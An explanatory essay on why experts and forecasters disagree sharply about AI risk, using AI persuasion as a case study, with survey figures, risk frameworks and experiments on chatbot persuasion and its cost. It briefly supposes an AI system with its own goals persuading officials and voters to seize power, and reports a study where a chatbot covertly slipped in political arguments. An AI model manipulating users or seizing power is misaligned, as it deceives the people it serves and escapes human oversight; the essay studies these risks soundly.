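# Why Informed People Disagree by Orders of Magnitude About AI Risks: The Case of Persuasion

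## How far apart the estimates are

AI risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence causes serious harm, from fraud to human extinction. At the severe end, researchers worry mostly about systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend, and about people using capable systems to do damage they could not have done alone. In May 2023, many of the field's best-known scientists signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement gave no probability, and the estimates of well-informed people can differ by a factor of a hundred or more.

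In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 22 people who disagreed about AI to work together for eight weeks. At the end, the median member of the worried half put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while the median sceptic put it at 0.12%. An existential catastrophe here means human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers.

One side's estimate, 20%, is about 167 times the other's, 0.12%. That is a little over two orders of magnitude, an order of magnitude being a factor of ten. The ratio shows the disagreement better than the difference, which is about 20 percentage points. Estimates of 40% and 60% are also 20 points apart, but two people who gave those answers would hold fairly similar views.

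Odds are more useful still, because evidence multiplies them. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not, so 20% is odds of 1 to 4 and 0.12% is odds of about 1 to 832. Those differ by a factor of 208. If an observation is twice as probable in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that is not, anyone who sees it should double their odds, whatever their starting estimate. A sceptic who started at 0.12% and saw seven such observations, each independent of the rest, would arrive at about 13%, and an eighth would raise the figure to about 24%. The two groups are therefore nearly eight doublings apart, while 40% and 60% are only slightly more than one doubling apart.

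### The tournament of 2022

The institute had found the same split a year earlier in a much larger exercise, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. From June to October 2022, 169 people forecast the chances of disaster from AI, nuclear weapons, disease and other causes. Some were professional experts on one of these subjects. The others were superforecasters, generalists whom the psychologist Philip Tetlock had picked out in earlier contests for their accurate short-range forecasts of events such as foreign elections and changes in the price of gold. Rose Hadshar, in an account written with the institute, counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but these figures are probably reversed, since 88 superforecasters answered the AI questions.

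Ezra Karger, an economist who helped run the tournament, explained its design in the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). Participants first made forecasts alone, then revised them in teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters. Next the organisers merged the teams, so that experts and superforecasters had to argue with each other. Finally, each team looked at the other teams' forecasts. Participants gave reasons for their forecasts at every stage, writing more than five million words in total.

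Rewarding people for accurate forecasts about 2100 is difficult, so the organisers paid for things they could judge sooner. They set aside money to reward accuracy on questions whose answers would be known in 2024 and 2030, and they gave cash prizes to participants whose comments and explanations were voted most useful by their teammates. On the long-range questions, participants gave their own forecasts and also guessed what the superforecasters and the experts would answer. The organisers scored these guesses, a method they call reciprocal scoring.

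They also spent about six months on definitions, so the two groups were at least answering the same question. A catastrophe meant that AI causes the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. Extinction meant that it leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive. These were the median forecasts:

| AI causes... | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Domain experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
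| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Extinction | Domain experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

The AI experts' estimates for 2100 are higher than the superforecasters' by a factor of nearly six for catastrophe and about eight for extinction. In percentage points, the gap is larger for catastrophe (almost ten points) than for extinction (under three). The largest ratio in the table, a factor of 200, is for extinction by 2030, which both groups thought extremely unlikely.

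Months of argument did little to close the gap. In their first private forecasts, the AI experts put extinction by 2100 at 6% and the superforecasters put it at 0.5%. The difference between the two groups later fell from 5.5 percentage points to about 2.6, and the ratio fell from twelve to eight. Karger was reluctant to attribute even that change to persuasion, because the news was changing at the time and more experts than superforecasters dropped out. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side had materially moved the other.

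Both groups put the chance of extinction from causes outside human control, such as asteroids, at about 0.004%, so the experts were not more pessimistic about everything. The geological record gives a base rate for such causes, a count of how often similar events have happened before, but no such count exists for AI.

Superforecasters' doubts that powerful AI would ever arrive don't explain most of the gap between them and the experts. In a survey after the tournament, the organisers asked both groups to assume that by 2070 cheap AI systems could fully replace human labour, or had changed the economy as profoundly as that would. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose to 1%, from 0.225% among those who took the survey. The experts' median rose from 2% to 6%, which was still six times the superforecasters' figure.

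These medians are limited evidence of what "experts" think. The organisers recruited through professional networks and accepted people willing to give four months to the task. Karger acknowledged that some of the experts had ties to effective altruism, a movement in which worry about AI is common. Selection also affected the superforecaster group, since three superforecasters declined to take part because they thought the risks too slight to be worth forecasting. Everyone stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found the two groups almost equally accurate on the 38 questions that have come due.

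### The spread inside each group

A median also doesn't show how much the members of a group disagree. In the individual answers, which the institute released, the AI experts' forecasts of extinction by 2030 span about ten orders of magnitude. Their forecasts for 2100 are closer together, but apart from two very low answers they range from about one in a thousand to near certainty. Among the superforecasters, the highest forecast for 2100 is about 100 billion times the lowest one above zero, and a few people answered zero.

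The far end of that range deserves some scepticism, because few people have practice telling a one-in-a-million event from a one-in-a-billion one, and nobody can check afterwards who was right. Even without the extreme answers, the spread within each group is much larger than the factor of eight between the groups' medians, so a person's profession predicts their estimate rather poorly. Hadshar reports that the five AI experts who were best at guessing other people's forecasts had a median of 0.24% for extinction by 2100, below the figure for superforecasters as a whole. Five people are too few to generalise from, but they had AI expertise and their median was still lower than the typical expert's estimate.

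### What public figures have said

Outside such exercises, people in the field trade estimates of what they call P(doom), short for the probability of doom, but seldom define it. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) reports an unusually specific estimate from 2026 by Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, who put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Because he specified the harm and the deadline, his estimate can be compared with those from the tournament. In 2022, the superforecasters put the chance of extinction by 2050 at 0.03%. Hubinger's figure is more than 300 times as high, even though his deadline is earlier. Four years of rapid progress in AI may explain some of the gap, and the same superforecasters might well answer differently now.

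Other well-known estimates are harder to compare. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has given a 10–25% chance that "something goes really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale ...", as quoted in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). He
 specified neither a date nor any deaths. Nor did Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI research, who in 2023 gave a 20% chance of a future that "turns out catastrophic". The same paper cites a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, in which 38% gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Their estimates assumed that someone builds AI able to outperform people at every task. A respondent who thought such AI had an even chance of appearing would have to halve their estimate and choose a deadline before comparing it with Hubinger's.

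Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel prize for work on neural networks, told the BBC that 10% was "not unreasonable" and that nobody really knows how to make a sensible estimate. Harford takes the second remark more seriously than the first, and doubts that swapping such figures is a good way to begin a conversation about regulation. He also describes an alternative called the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project involving Tetlock. In it, AI systems make the forecasts, and the questions start with losses small enough to observe. The systems estimate the chance that AI kills about a billion people at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. The 5% upper limit happens to match the human experts' median from 2022.

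### When the ratio matters

Estimates of a risk that differ by a factor of 167 can often support the same policy. If we count only the roughly eight billion people now alive, a 20% risk of extinction is an expected loss of 1.6 billion lives, and a 0.12% risk is an expected loss of 9.6 million. A precaution that removed one hundredth of the danger would save an expected 16 million lives on the first estimate and 96,000 on the second. Compulsory safety testing looks worthwhile on either estimate. A worldwide halt to AI development would require people to forgo much more, so it could be justified on the higher estimate but not on the lower.

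Several of the sceptics in the 2023 project also said that even their own low estimates were cause for concern. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1% chance that 60% of humanity dies and a 25% chance, because both were "too damn high". (Both remarks refer to a 1% risk, which is about eight times the sceptics' median estimate of 0.12%.) Tournament participants showed similar concern when the organisers asked them to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the various risks. Experts and superforecasters both gave AI the largest share. Superforecasters put nuclear weapons first only when they had $50 billion to distribute in a world that was spending nothing on any of the risks.

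Karger thinks the right unit depends on what the number is for. In a cost-benefit calculation, the probability multiplies the damage, so a tenfold disagreement about risk becomes a tenfold disagreement about how much to spend. If a government instead wants to keep the chance of catastrophe below 5%, a disagreement matters only if the estimates fall on opposite sides of that threshold, as the tournament's 12% and 2.13% do.

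### Persuasion as a test case

Persuasion risk is the danger that AI changes what people believe or do in a way that causes serious harm. It is a better subject than extinction for finding out why people disagree, because part of it can be measured today, while nobody can run an experiment on extinction. In large experiments with publicly available results, researchers have recorded people's views on a question, had them discuss it with an AI system, and recorded their views again.

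OpenAI removed persuasion from its list of severe risks in 2025, but an MIT expert panel ranked false information among the five most severe risks in 2026. Both could consult the same published experiments, so a lack of data probably doesn't fully explain the disagreement.

Ignorance of the arguments might explain part of the disagreement. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI researchers, found that those least familiar with AI safety ideas were also the least worried about catastrophe. The causation could run either way, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety. The tournament is also evidence against ignorance as a full explanation, because its participants spent months reading each other's arguments and their estimates changed little.

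People who had all read the same things could still disagree for other reasons. They may start from different beliefs about how easily societies come to harm, and so need different amounts of evidence to reach the same estimate. They may weigh the same result differently. If one conversation shifts opinion by a few points, that is alarming to someone who applies the shift to a whole electorate, but trivial to someone who expects it to fade within weeks. Or they may accept the result but disagree about how a changed opinion would lead to serious harm. The wording of the question and the answer scale may raise or lower estimates regardless of what people believe. People may also have different events in mind, as OpenAI and the MIT panel perhaps did, since false information can do damage without persuading anyone, and a persuasive message can be entirely true.

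## Different definitions of the harm

People use the phrase "persuasion risk" for at least five dangers. An AI system might shift political opinion. Criminals might use AI to defraud people or manipulate a chosen victim, for instance by imitating a relative's voice. Convincing AI-generated falsehoods might become so common that a society no longer has shared facts. Lonely users might become emotionally dependent on a chatbot and do whatever it suggests. And a would-be dictator, or an AI system with its own goals, might use persuasion to seize power by winning over so many officials, soldiers or voters that nobody could stop them.

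Suppose two people agree that very costly fraud is quite likely and that an AI-assisted coup is very unlikely. If an interviewer asks them for the risk from AI persuasion, one may think of fraud and say 50%, while the other thinks of coups and says 0.5%. Their answers differ by two orders of magnitude only because they interpreted the question differently.

### Where persuasion sits in the MIT study

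Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) published the MIT ranking of AI risks in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They asked 272 experts in 37 countries about 24 risks over the five years to 2030. They used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read a summary of everyone's ratings and reasons, and may then change their own answers. The three rounds ran between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them. Each expert rated only the risks they said they knew about.

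None of the 24 categories is simply "persuasion". "False information", which reached the top five, covers AI systems that spread falsehoods inadvertently. Deliberate propaganda comes under "disinformation, surveillance, and influence at scale", and scams come under "fraud, scams, and targeted manipulation". The loss of a shared reality has its own category, as does overreliance, which includes emotional dependence. The ability to persuade appears in "dangerous capabilities", along with weapons design, hacking and several other skills.

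An expert who is thinking of chatbots that give wrong medical advice could therefore rank false information high among AI risks and still believe that AI will never be unusually good at changing minds.

For three of the categories that bear on persuasion, the experts' average estimates of the probability of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 were 21.5% (dangerous capabilities), 18.0% (concentration of power) and 12.8% (false information). These estimates assume that governments and companies take no new precautions specific to AI. The first two categories include risks other than persuasion, so an expert's estimate for dangerous capabilities might mostly reflect the risk of biological weapons. The estimate for false information is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.9% to 18.1%.

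The experts' written comments suggest that not all of them kept to the definitions. Under false information, one expert discussed scams, which had their own category, and estimated that Australia loses about $10 billion a year to them. Another wrote about falsehoods that keep "fascist governments in power", which sounds like deliberate propaganda. A third doubted that AI would add much harm, because people already believe a lot of misinformation from sources such as television news. An average of answers like these isn't quite a forecast of the harm from false information.

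Saeri and colleagues also asked all the experts to pick the three risks that worried them most. Disinformation and influence came third, chosen by 22.1%, and 21.6% chose the loss of consensus reality. Neither is among the five risks with the highest average severity. Overreliance ranked eighth for concern but twentieth for severity. As one explanation, Saeri and colleagues suggest that experts may care about some harms that the severity scale doesn't fully capture.

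### What counted as catastrophic

For each risk, experts divided 100 points among five severity levels, from negligible to catastrophic. MIT FutureTech, the research group that ran the study, published the full scale, which describes each level for ten kinds of harm. An outcome is catastrophic if it kills more than a million people or costs at least $100 billion. It is also catastrophic if it leads to "global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in", a total surveillance state, or a breakdown of trust so severe that people cannot discern facts. If a risk could do several kinds of harm, experts were to use the highest level that any of those harms reached.

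That instruction makes the catastrophic level much easier to reach than the phrase "more than a million deaths" suggests. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the ten kinds of harm aren't equally grave at the same level, and suggest that authoritarian lock-in may be closer in gravity to 100 million deaths than to one million. A loss of $100 billion is surely at the less grave end, since most people would accept it to prevent a million deaths.

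The scale is also inconsistent for persuasion. Under democratic norms, it rates election interference with widespread misinformation campaigns as a "minor" harm, the second-lowest level. Mass radicalisation, with nationwide disinformation and social unrest as examples, appears under toxic content as "severe", the second-highest level. An expert imagining one large propaganda campaign could therefore rate it "minor" or "severe", although the instruction to use the highest level favours "severe".

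The financial threshold is also a problem because the question allowed experts to add up losses from many separate crimes. One expert evidently did, treating $20 billion a year, or $100 billion over five years, as catastrophic. On that reading, ordinary crime reaches the threshold without any new technology. The FBI recorded nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025, and five years at that rate would total about $104 billion. After noticing a similar problem in pilot tests, Saeri and colleagues had raised the threshold from $10 billion to $100 billion, because some of the risks already caused more than $10 billion of damage a year.

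The study's best-known result is that 18 of the 24 risks each had at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome. In a press release, the University of Queensland (2026) quoted a description of this as a 10% chance of a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights. That is accurate if the 10% is read as the chance of at least one of these outcomes. The experts did not separately estimate the probability of a million deaths, so nobody can derive it from the results.

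MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary for general readers, adds that a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years would be intolerable under most established risk-management frameworks. One of the guidelines behind that comparison is for dam safety, where the catastrophe is a flood that kills people. A regulator might not apply the same standard to a 10% chance of losing $100 billion worldwide.

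### The MIT panel and the forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey from May and June 2026 of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a group that the institute surveys repeatedly. The median expert put the chance that AI causes a global catastrophe by 2030 at 0.08% if AI progresses slowly and 1% if it progresses rapidly. The MIT panel's highest figure, 21.5%, is about 270 times the first estimate and about 21 times the second.

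The two surveys differ in nearly every respect:

| | MIT panel | LEAP experts |
|---|---|---|
| Date | September–November 2025 | May–June 2026 |
| Harm | Over 1 million deaths, at least $100 billion in losses, or an intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation | Death of more than 10% of humanity within five years |
| Cause | Each of 24 risks separately | AI as a whole |
| Assumption | No new precautions specific to AI | Slow or rapid progress in AI |
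| Who answered | People who claimed expertise in the particular risk | A standing panel of AI experts |
| Reported average | Mean | Median |
| Estimate for 2030 | At least 10% for 18 of 24 risks | 0.08% or 1% |

Ten per cent of humanity is about 800 million people, so even the death toll has to be 800 times higher in LEAP's question than in MIT's. Saeri and colleagues cite this difference to explain why the forecasters in the 2022 tournament gave much lower estimates for 2030. The other differences matter too. For example, a few very high answers can raise a mean without moving a median, and people who specialise in a danger may be unusually worried about it.

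Assumptions about precautions and the rate of progress also change the estimates. When the MIT experts assumed that governments and companies would take practical, cost-effective precautions, their estimate for dangerous capabilities fell from 21.5% to 12%. The LEAP experts' estimate for 2030 was more than twelve times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress, and their estimates for 2050 and 2100 were five times as high. A person who gives a single number without naming a scenario has to combine the forecasts for slow and rapid progress, so two people who agree on both forecasts may still give different totals because they expect different rates of progress.

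The LEAP panel also estimated the probability of a much smaller disaster, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does at least $100 billion of damage. The experts' median for such an event by 2050 was 62%. Their median for the death of more than 10% of humanity by the same year was 1% with slow progress and 5% with rapid progress. They therefore considered the smaller disaster roughly 12 to 62 times as likely, although the comparison is inexact because the question about it didn't specify a rate of progress. A journalist could report either result as "what experts think about AI disasters", and readers would get opposite impressions depending on which one was chosen.

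The threshold can even change which group looks more worried. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters were far less worried than experts about catastrophe and extinction. But the median superforecaster later gave 70% for the smaller event, slightly more than the experts, while members of the public gave only 35%. Evidently, someone can be sceptical that AI will kill 800 million people and still expect it to kill 50.

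The smaller event also helps check the MIT results. LEAP experts gave a one-in-four chance that it would happen by 2031, apparently assuming it happens at all. Multiplying that by the 62% chance that it does gives roughly 15%. Nobody on the panel gave that figure, and the product of two medians need not be the median of the products, but it should be about right. It falls within the range of the MIT panel's estimates for individual risks, so those estimates no longer look wildly pessimistic.

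The panels may still disagree. LEAP's threshold for deaths is 20,000 times lower than MIT's, which should make LEAP's estimate higher, but MIT counted damage to democracy and privacy, and LEAP did not. The MIT estimates also apply to one risk at a time, and the chance that at least one of the 24 risks turns catastrophic must be higher than most of the individual estimates. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. Saeri and colleagues warn against combining the estimates this way, since the outcomes are probably correlated and they never asked for the combined probability. Still, the gap of up to 270-fold has shrunk enough that the remaining differences in wording and in who answered could plausibly explain it.

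Neither result is mainly about persuasion. LEAP's forecasters thought the smaller event would most likely come from critical infrastructure errors or cyberattacks, followed by military systems. Persuasion appears more clearly in their cybercrime forecasts. The median expert expected annual losses reported to the FBI to reach $46 billion by 2031 with slow AI progress and $70 billion with rapid progress. Many respondents named AI-enabled deception as a main cause, including deepfakes, automated targeting and personalised messages.

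The five meanings of persuasion risk would meet the three thresholds in different ways:

| Danger | 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | MIT's catastrophic level | Death of over 10% of humanity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifts in political opinion | Only if violence or an economic shock follows | If democracy collapses worldwide | Only through a war or similar disaster |
| Fraud and manipulation of individuals | If a single fraud is large enough | If losses add up to $100 billion | Very hard to imagine |
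| Loss of shared facts | Only if deaths or damage follow | Yes, without any deaths | Through a war, or a pandemic that people refuse to fight |
| Emotional dependence | Perhaps, if many separate deaths count as one event | Unlikely, unless harm is extremely widespread | Very hard to imagine |
| Seizure of power | If the takeover is violent | Yes, as authoritarian lock-in | Only if the new rulers cause mass death |

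A forecaster who gives 0.1% for the last column and 25% for the middle one may have a perfectly coherent view of persuasion.

### Whether AI caused it

Definitions of AI risk also have to specify which disasters count as caused by AI. In a comment on Slattery (2026), in *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI*, an online summary of the MIT study, Vasco Grilo asked how much the estimates would change if they covered all sources of risk instead of just AI. If they barely changed, he suggested, AI might not have increased the danger, and people might connect it with every danger only because it is becoming part of everything.

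A criminal who would have written a fraudulent email by hand in 2020 now has a language model write it. If the victim loses the same amount of money, AI was involved in the crime but added nothing to the loss. A forecaster who counts all losses from fraud involving AI will therefore report a larger risk than one who counts only the losses AI added.

LEAP's experts faced the same difficulty when forecasting much larger disasters. Assuming rapid progress, their median forecast was 10% for an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 and 15% for a catastrophe from any cause. The institute also calculated the share of catastrophic risk that each expert attributed to AI. The median share was about two-thirds in the rapid scenario and about 30% in the slow one. Those who gave AI a large share argued that it is becoming so entangled with other dangers that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. Others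 rejected that premise and considered the dangers that don't involve AI substantial. Forecasters could agree on the chance that AI-written propaganda will help start a nuclear war between two countries already close to fighting, but disagree about whether to count that war as an AI-caused catastrophe.

### Bad futures without extinction

The gap between 20% and 0.12% came from a question about existential catastrophe by 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute counted only extinction or a permanent collapse in which the world economy falls below $1 trillion a year or the human population becomes tiny. This is a demanding definition, since the world economy is now more than $100 trillion a year.

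Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objected to the focus on extinction and collapse in an online discussion of the project, because he thought many of the worst outcomes would count as neither. If AI systems took control from humans, they might run a very large economy and leave many people alive. He made the same point about existential risks that don't involve an AI takeover, such as humanity going "collectively insane" or a permanent totalitarian regime. A catastrophe of persuasion would most naturally take one of these last two forms. Someone who thought AI propaganda had a 15% chance of creating a permanent world dictatorship, and almost no chance of killing everyone, would have to give a very low answer to the institute's question and would therefore look like a sceptic.

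Josh Rosenberg of the institute accepted that such details would be useful for later studies. His reply, in *All of Jhrosenberg's Comments + Replies*, also explains why the team chose a narrower definition. They had wanted one closer to the philosopher Toby Ord's, in which an existential catastrophe destroys humanity's long-term potential. But even after interviewing experts, they couldn't find satisfactory criteria for judging whether an "unrecoverable dystopia" had occurred. Their advisers from the worried side thought that extinction and collapse would cover enough of the danger. Forecasting questions need criteria that a judge could apply, so they tend to cover harms that can be counted and leave out loss of freedom or of shared facts, even if the people writing the questions care about those harms.

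The two groups in the same project disagreed much less when the question was broader. When the institute asked its 22 participants about a wider set of bad outcomes from AI over the next 1,000 years, the sceptics' median was 30% and the worried group's was 40%. The ratio between the medians fell from 167 to 1.3, and the odds ratio fell from 208 to about 1.6.

Both the outcome and the deadline had changed, so it is impossible to tell how much of the convergence came from each. The deadline probably mattered, because the sceptics' median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450. If they were right, few of the consequences could arrive by 2100. Although the groups' estimates of 30% and 40% were similar, different people may have been thinking of different bad outcomes in different centuries. Still, the sceptics' estimate was too high for them to be described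 as people who think that AI will almost certainly turn out fine.

### How companies and the EU classify persuasion

Institutions that decide which dangers to monitor must make the same choices about what counts as harm. In December 2023, OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework, a plan for testing its models for severe risks. The four tracked categories were persuasion, cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and the ability of models to act autonomously. OpenAI defined the most extreme level of persuasion as the ability to convince almost anyone to act against their own interests.

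OpenAI dropped persuasion from the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, which set five criteria for tracking a capability. The capability must be measurable, and there must be a plausible way for it to cause severe harm. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The harm must also be new, meaning that people could not have caused it with the tools of 2021, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy.

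Political persuasion fits these criteria badly. Propaganda was common long before 2021, its effects usually build up slowly, and voters can often reverse a bad result at a later election. Most importantly, a corrupted election may kill nobody and do no measurable economic damage. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion by restricting political campaigning and lobbying in its rules of use and by investigating misuse. That is a reasonable way to handle a danger that doesn't meet the criteria, but it doesn't settle whether the criteria are right. Courtney Radsch, a technology and media researcher, told *Fortune* that the decision ignored context. She argued that persuasion could be extremely dangerous for children, people who know little about AI and people in authoritarian countries. Harm to these groups can be serious without approaching thousands of deaths.

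In September 2025 Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to the capabilities that its safety framework covers. A model reaches the threshold if someone could misuse it to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, and if this could reasonably be expected to cause severe harm. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, also lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that developers who sign its safety chapter must assess. The code covers the manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers, and it mentions damage to democratic processes and fundamental rights. OpenAI's definition of severe harm excludes such damage unless it leads to deaths or economic losses. OpenAI and the EU could therefore classify persuasion differently even if they agreed on everything that AI is likely to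 do.

The median expert in LEAP gives a roughly 25% chance that, if AI progresses rapidly, at least two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies will become authoritarian by 2040. Whether this would count as severe harm depends on the definition. It would not in itself meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm or LEAP's definition of a global catastrophe, but it would probably be "severe" on the MIT scale, where authoritarian takeover is at that level and only a global collapse of democracy is catastrophic.

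### Gaps that remain when the wording is the same

Careful definitions remove some disagreements about AI risk, but not all. The two groups in the 2022 tournament used the same definitions and deadlines, as did the two sides in the 2023 project, yet in both cases their estimates were far apart. Experts on the MIT panel used the same severity scale and broadly agreed that the harm would be substantial, but they differed sharply on the probability of a catastrophe.

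The written explanations from LEAP suggest one reason for the disagreement. Some forecasters doubted that an AI disaster would ever kill 10% of humanity because they expected smaller disasters to come first and push governments into protective measures. They understood the threshold but disagreed with the other forecasters about how a limited harm could grow that large.

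## Different accounts of how persuasion would lead to harm

To judge whether a limited harm could grow into a catastrophe, a forecaster has to imagine the steps in between. In one account of how AI persuasion might end a democracy, somebody uses a highly persuasive AI system in an election campaign, reaches a large share of voters, and changes enough votes to decide the result. The winner then tries to remove the limits on their power, and courts, officials and later voters fail to stop them.

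All five steps have to happen, so the probability of the outcome is the product of their probabilities. Someone who gives each step 20% gets 0.032%, or about one in 3,000. Someone who gives each step 60% gets 7.8%, or about one in 13. The second estimate is 243 times the first, although the two people differ only by a factor of three on each step. They may disagree this much even if they accept the same definition of harm and the same experimental results, because no experiment covers most of these steps.

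### Where simple multiplication goes wrong

The product is correct only if each figure is a conditional probability, the chance of a step given that the earlier ones have happened. People who judge each step separately can easily forget this. A candidate who is willing to win through covert AI persuasion is probably more willing than most to attack the courts afterwards. Suppose each of five steps looks 20% likely on its own, but the last four rise to 60% each once the first has happened. The product is then 2.6%, 81 times what multiplying the original figures would give. An earlier step can also make later ones less likely. A scandal over AI propaganda might lead to protective laws, much as some of the LEAP forecasters expected smaller disasters to do.

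Multiplying the probabilities of the steps also gives the chance of only one route to the harm. The five steps above don't include a coup or a slow loss of trust in elections. If ten independent routes each had a 0.032% chance, the chance of at least one happening would be about 0.32%, so a forecaster who considers only one route may give an estimate ten times too low, even after multiplying carefully.

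Leaving out a step makes the estimate too high. If the five steps work only when no rival campaign has an equally good system, and the chance of that is 10%, the true probability is a tenth of the product of the five. A sceptic can also lower an estimate without learning anything, by splitting one step into several. If a 60% step is split into three and each is still given 60%, their combined probability is 22%. Each would need about 84% to keep the combined probability at 60%.

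### From an experiment to an electorate

Researchers have measured some of the steps for persuasion, so not all of the chain has to be guesswork. Suppose everyone accepts that one conversation with an AI system shifts support for a policy by 10 percentage points in an experiment. To estimate the shift in a whole population, multiply by the share of people who have such a conversation, the share of the effect that lasts, and the share that remains after the other side has made its case. With illustrative values, the results look like this:

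| | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Effect in the experiment | 10 points | 10 points |
| Share of people reached | 1% | 30% |
| Share of the effect that lasts | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Share left after opposing persuasion | 1/2 | 0.8 |
| Shift in the population | 0.017 points | 1.2 points |

The two results differ by a factor of 72, and reach alone accounts for a factor of 30. If everyone who changed their opinion also switched their vote between two candidates, the winning margin would shift by 2.4 points under the high estimate, enough to reverse a close election, and by about 34 votes in every 100,000 under the low estimate.

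Persistence is the best measured of the three multipliers. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports that 36–42% of the immediate effect of a conversation about British politics remained a month later. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) reports that a rise of about 13 points in support for a policy had shrunk to about 5 points after five weeks, which is 38% of the original effect. On an average of three related questions, 57% remained. People who know these results have little reason to differ by more than a factor of two about persistence over the first month, but any estimate of what remains after a year is still a guess.

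Measurements of reach differ much more. When Chen and colleagues advertised paid conversations with a chatbot on Meta's platforms, 73 of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement (0.9%) wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) paid people to use a general-purpose chatbot they had built, one version of which slipped in arguments about a universal basic income whenever the subject fitted. Over eight weeks, 60% of the users assigned to that version had at least one conversation that mentioned the policy.

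The second figure is 68 times the first. An outsider who must attract strangers to a political conversation should expect about 0.9%, while a company whose chatbot people already use could hope for far more. Even 60% took some effort. Only a third of users had encountered the subject after five weeks, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. Two people who seem to disagree about reach may therefore have different persuaders in mind.

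Nobody seems to have measured the last multiplier. In the usual experiment, a chatbot argues for one side and no one argues the other. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) points out that consequential public decisions typically involve rival parties competing for the same audience. If both parties had equally good AI, many voters might change their minds while the vote totals barely changed. The values of 1/2 and 0.8 in the table are therefore guesses, and a sceptic could defend a figure close to zero.

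### What it costs to persuade a voter

Chen and colleagues made the best attempt so far to fill in such a chain. They drew on the political scientist John Zaller's argument that a voter must receive a message before accepting it. Most studies of AI persuasion measure only acceptance, because they pay participants to receive the message.

Their first experiment, in December 2024, involved 5,198 Americans from Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid studies. Some watched a three-minute video in which a teacher argued that illegal immigrants should qualify for the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents. Others discussed the question with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an AI model from Anthropic, and a control group watched an unrelated video. The chatbot and the teacher were about equally persuasive, immediately and five weeks later. It made no difference whether the chatbot claimed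 to be human.

A second experiment, with 5,267 people, used a newer Claude model and real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds. It covered immigration, transgender people's use of public toilets and the minimum wage, with the last argued from the conservative side. Again, the chatbot had no consistent advantage. The two methods were therefore roughly equal on acceptance, so any difference in cost had to come from something else.

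For advertisements, Chen and colleagues started from the 5-point effect that remained after five weeks in the first experiment. People at home pay less attention to an advertisement than people in a paid study, so the researchers asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of the effect would survive on YouTube. The median answer was 14%, with a range of 1% to 60%. The researchers used the lowest answer, 1%, because real campaigns often have tiny effects and experts tend to overestimate persuasion. That left an effect of 0.05 points, or one persuaded voter for every 2,000 viewings, which costs $100 at 5 cents a viewing.

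Meta advertisements that offered users nothing for responding produced chatbot conversations at $3.68 each. Offering users $1 lowered the cost to $2.64, and recruiting through Prolific lowered it to $2.39. Assuming that each conversation had the full 5-point effect, each persuaded voter cost between $48 and $74.

So the researchers kept 1% of the experimental effect for advertisements and 100% for chatbots, and this choice drives the result. They acknowledged that it might flatter chatbots, partly because people recruited through Prolific seemed more willing to engage than people who came from Meta. Their other inputs give the following costs per persuaded voter if the same share of the effect survives for both methods:

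| Share of the effect that survives | Advertisements | Chatbots, with recruitment | Chatbots, if users are already there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $1 | $48–$74 | $1 |
| 14% | $7 | $340–$530 | $7 |
| 1% | $100 | $4,800–$7,400 | $100 |

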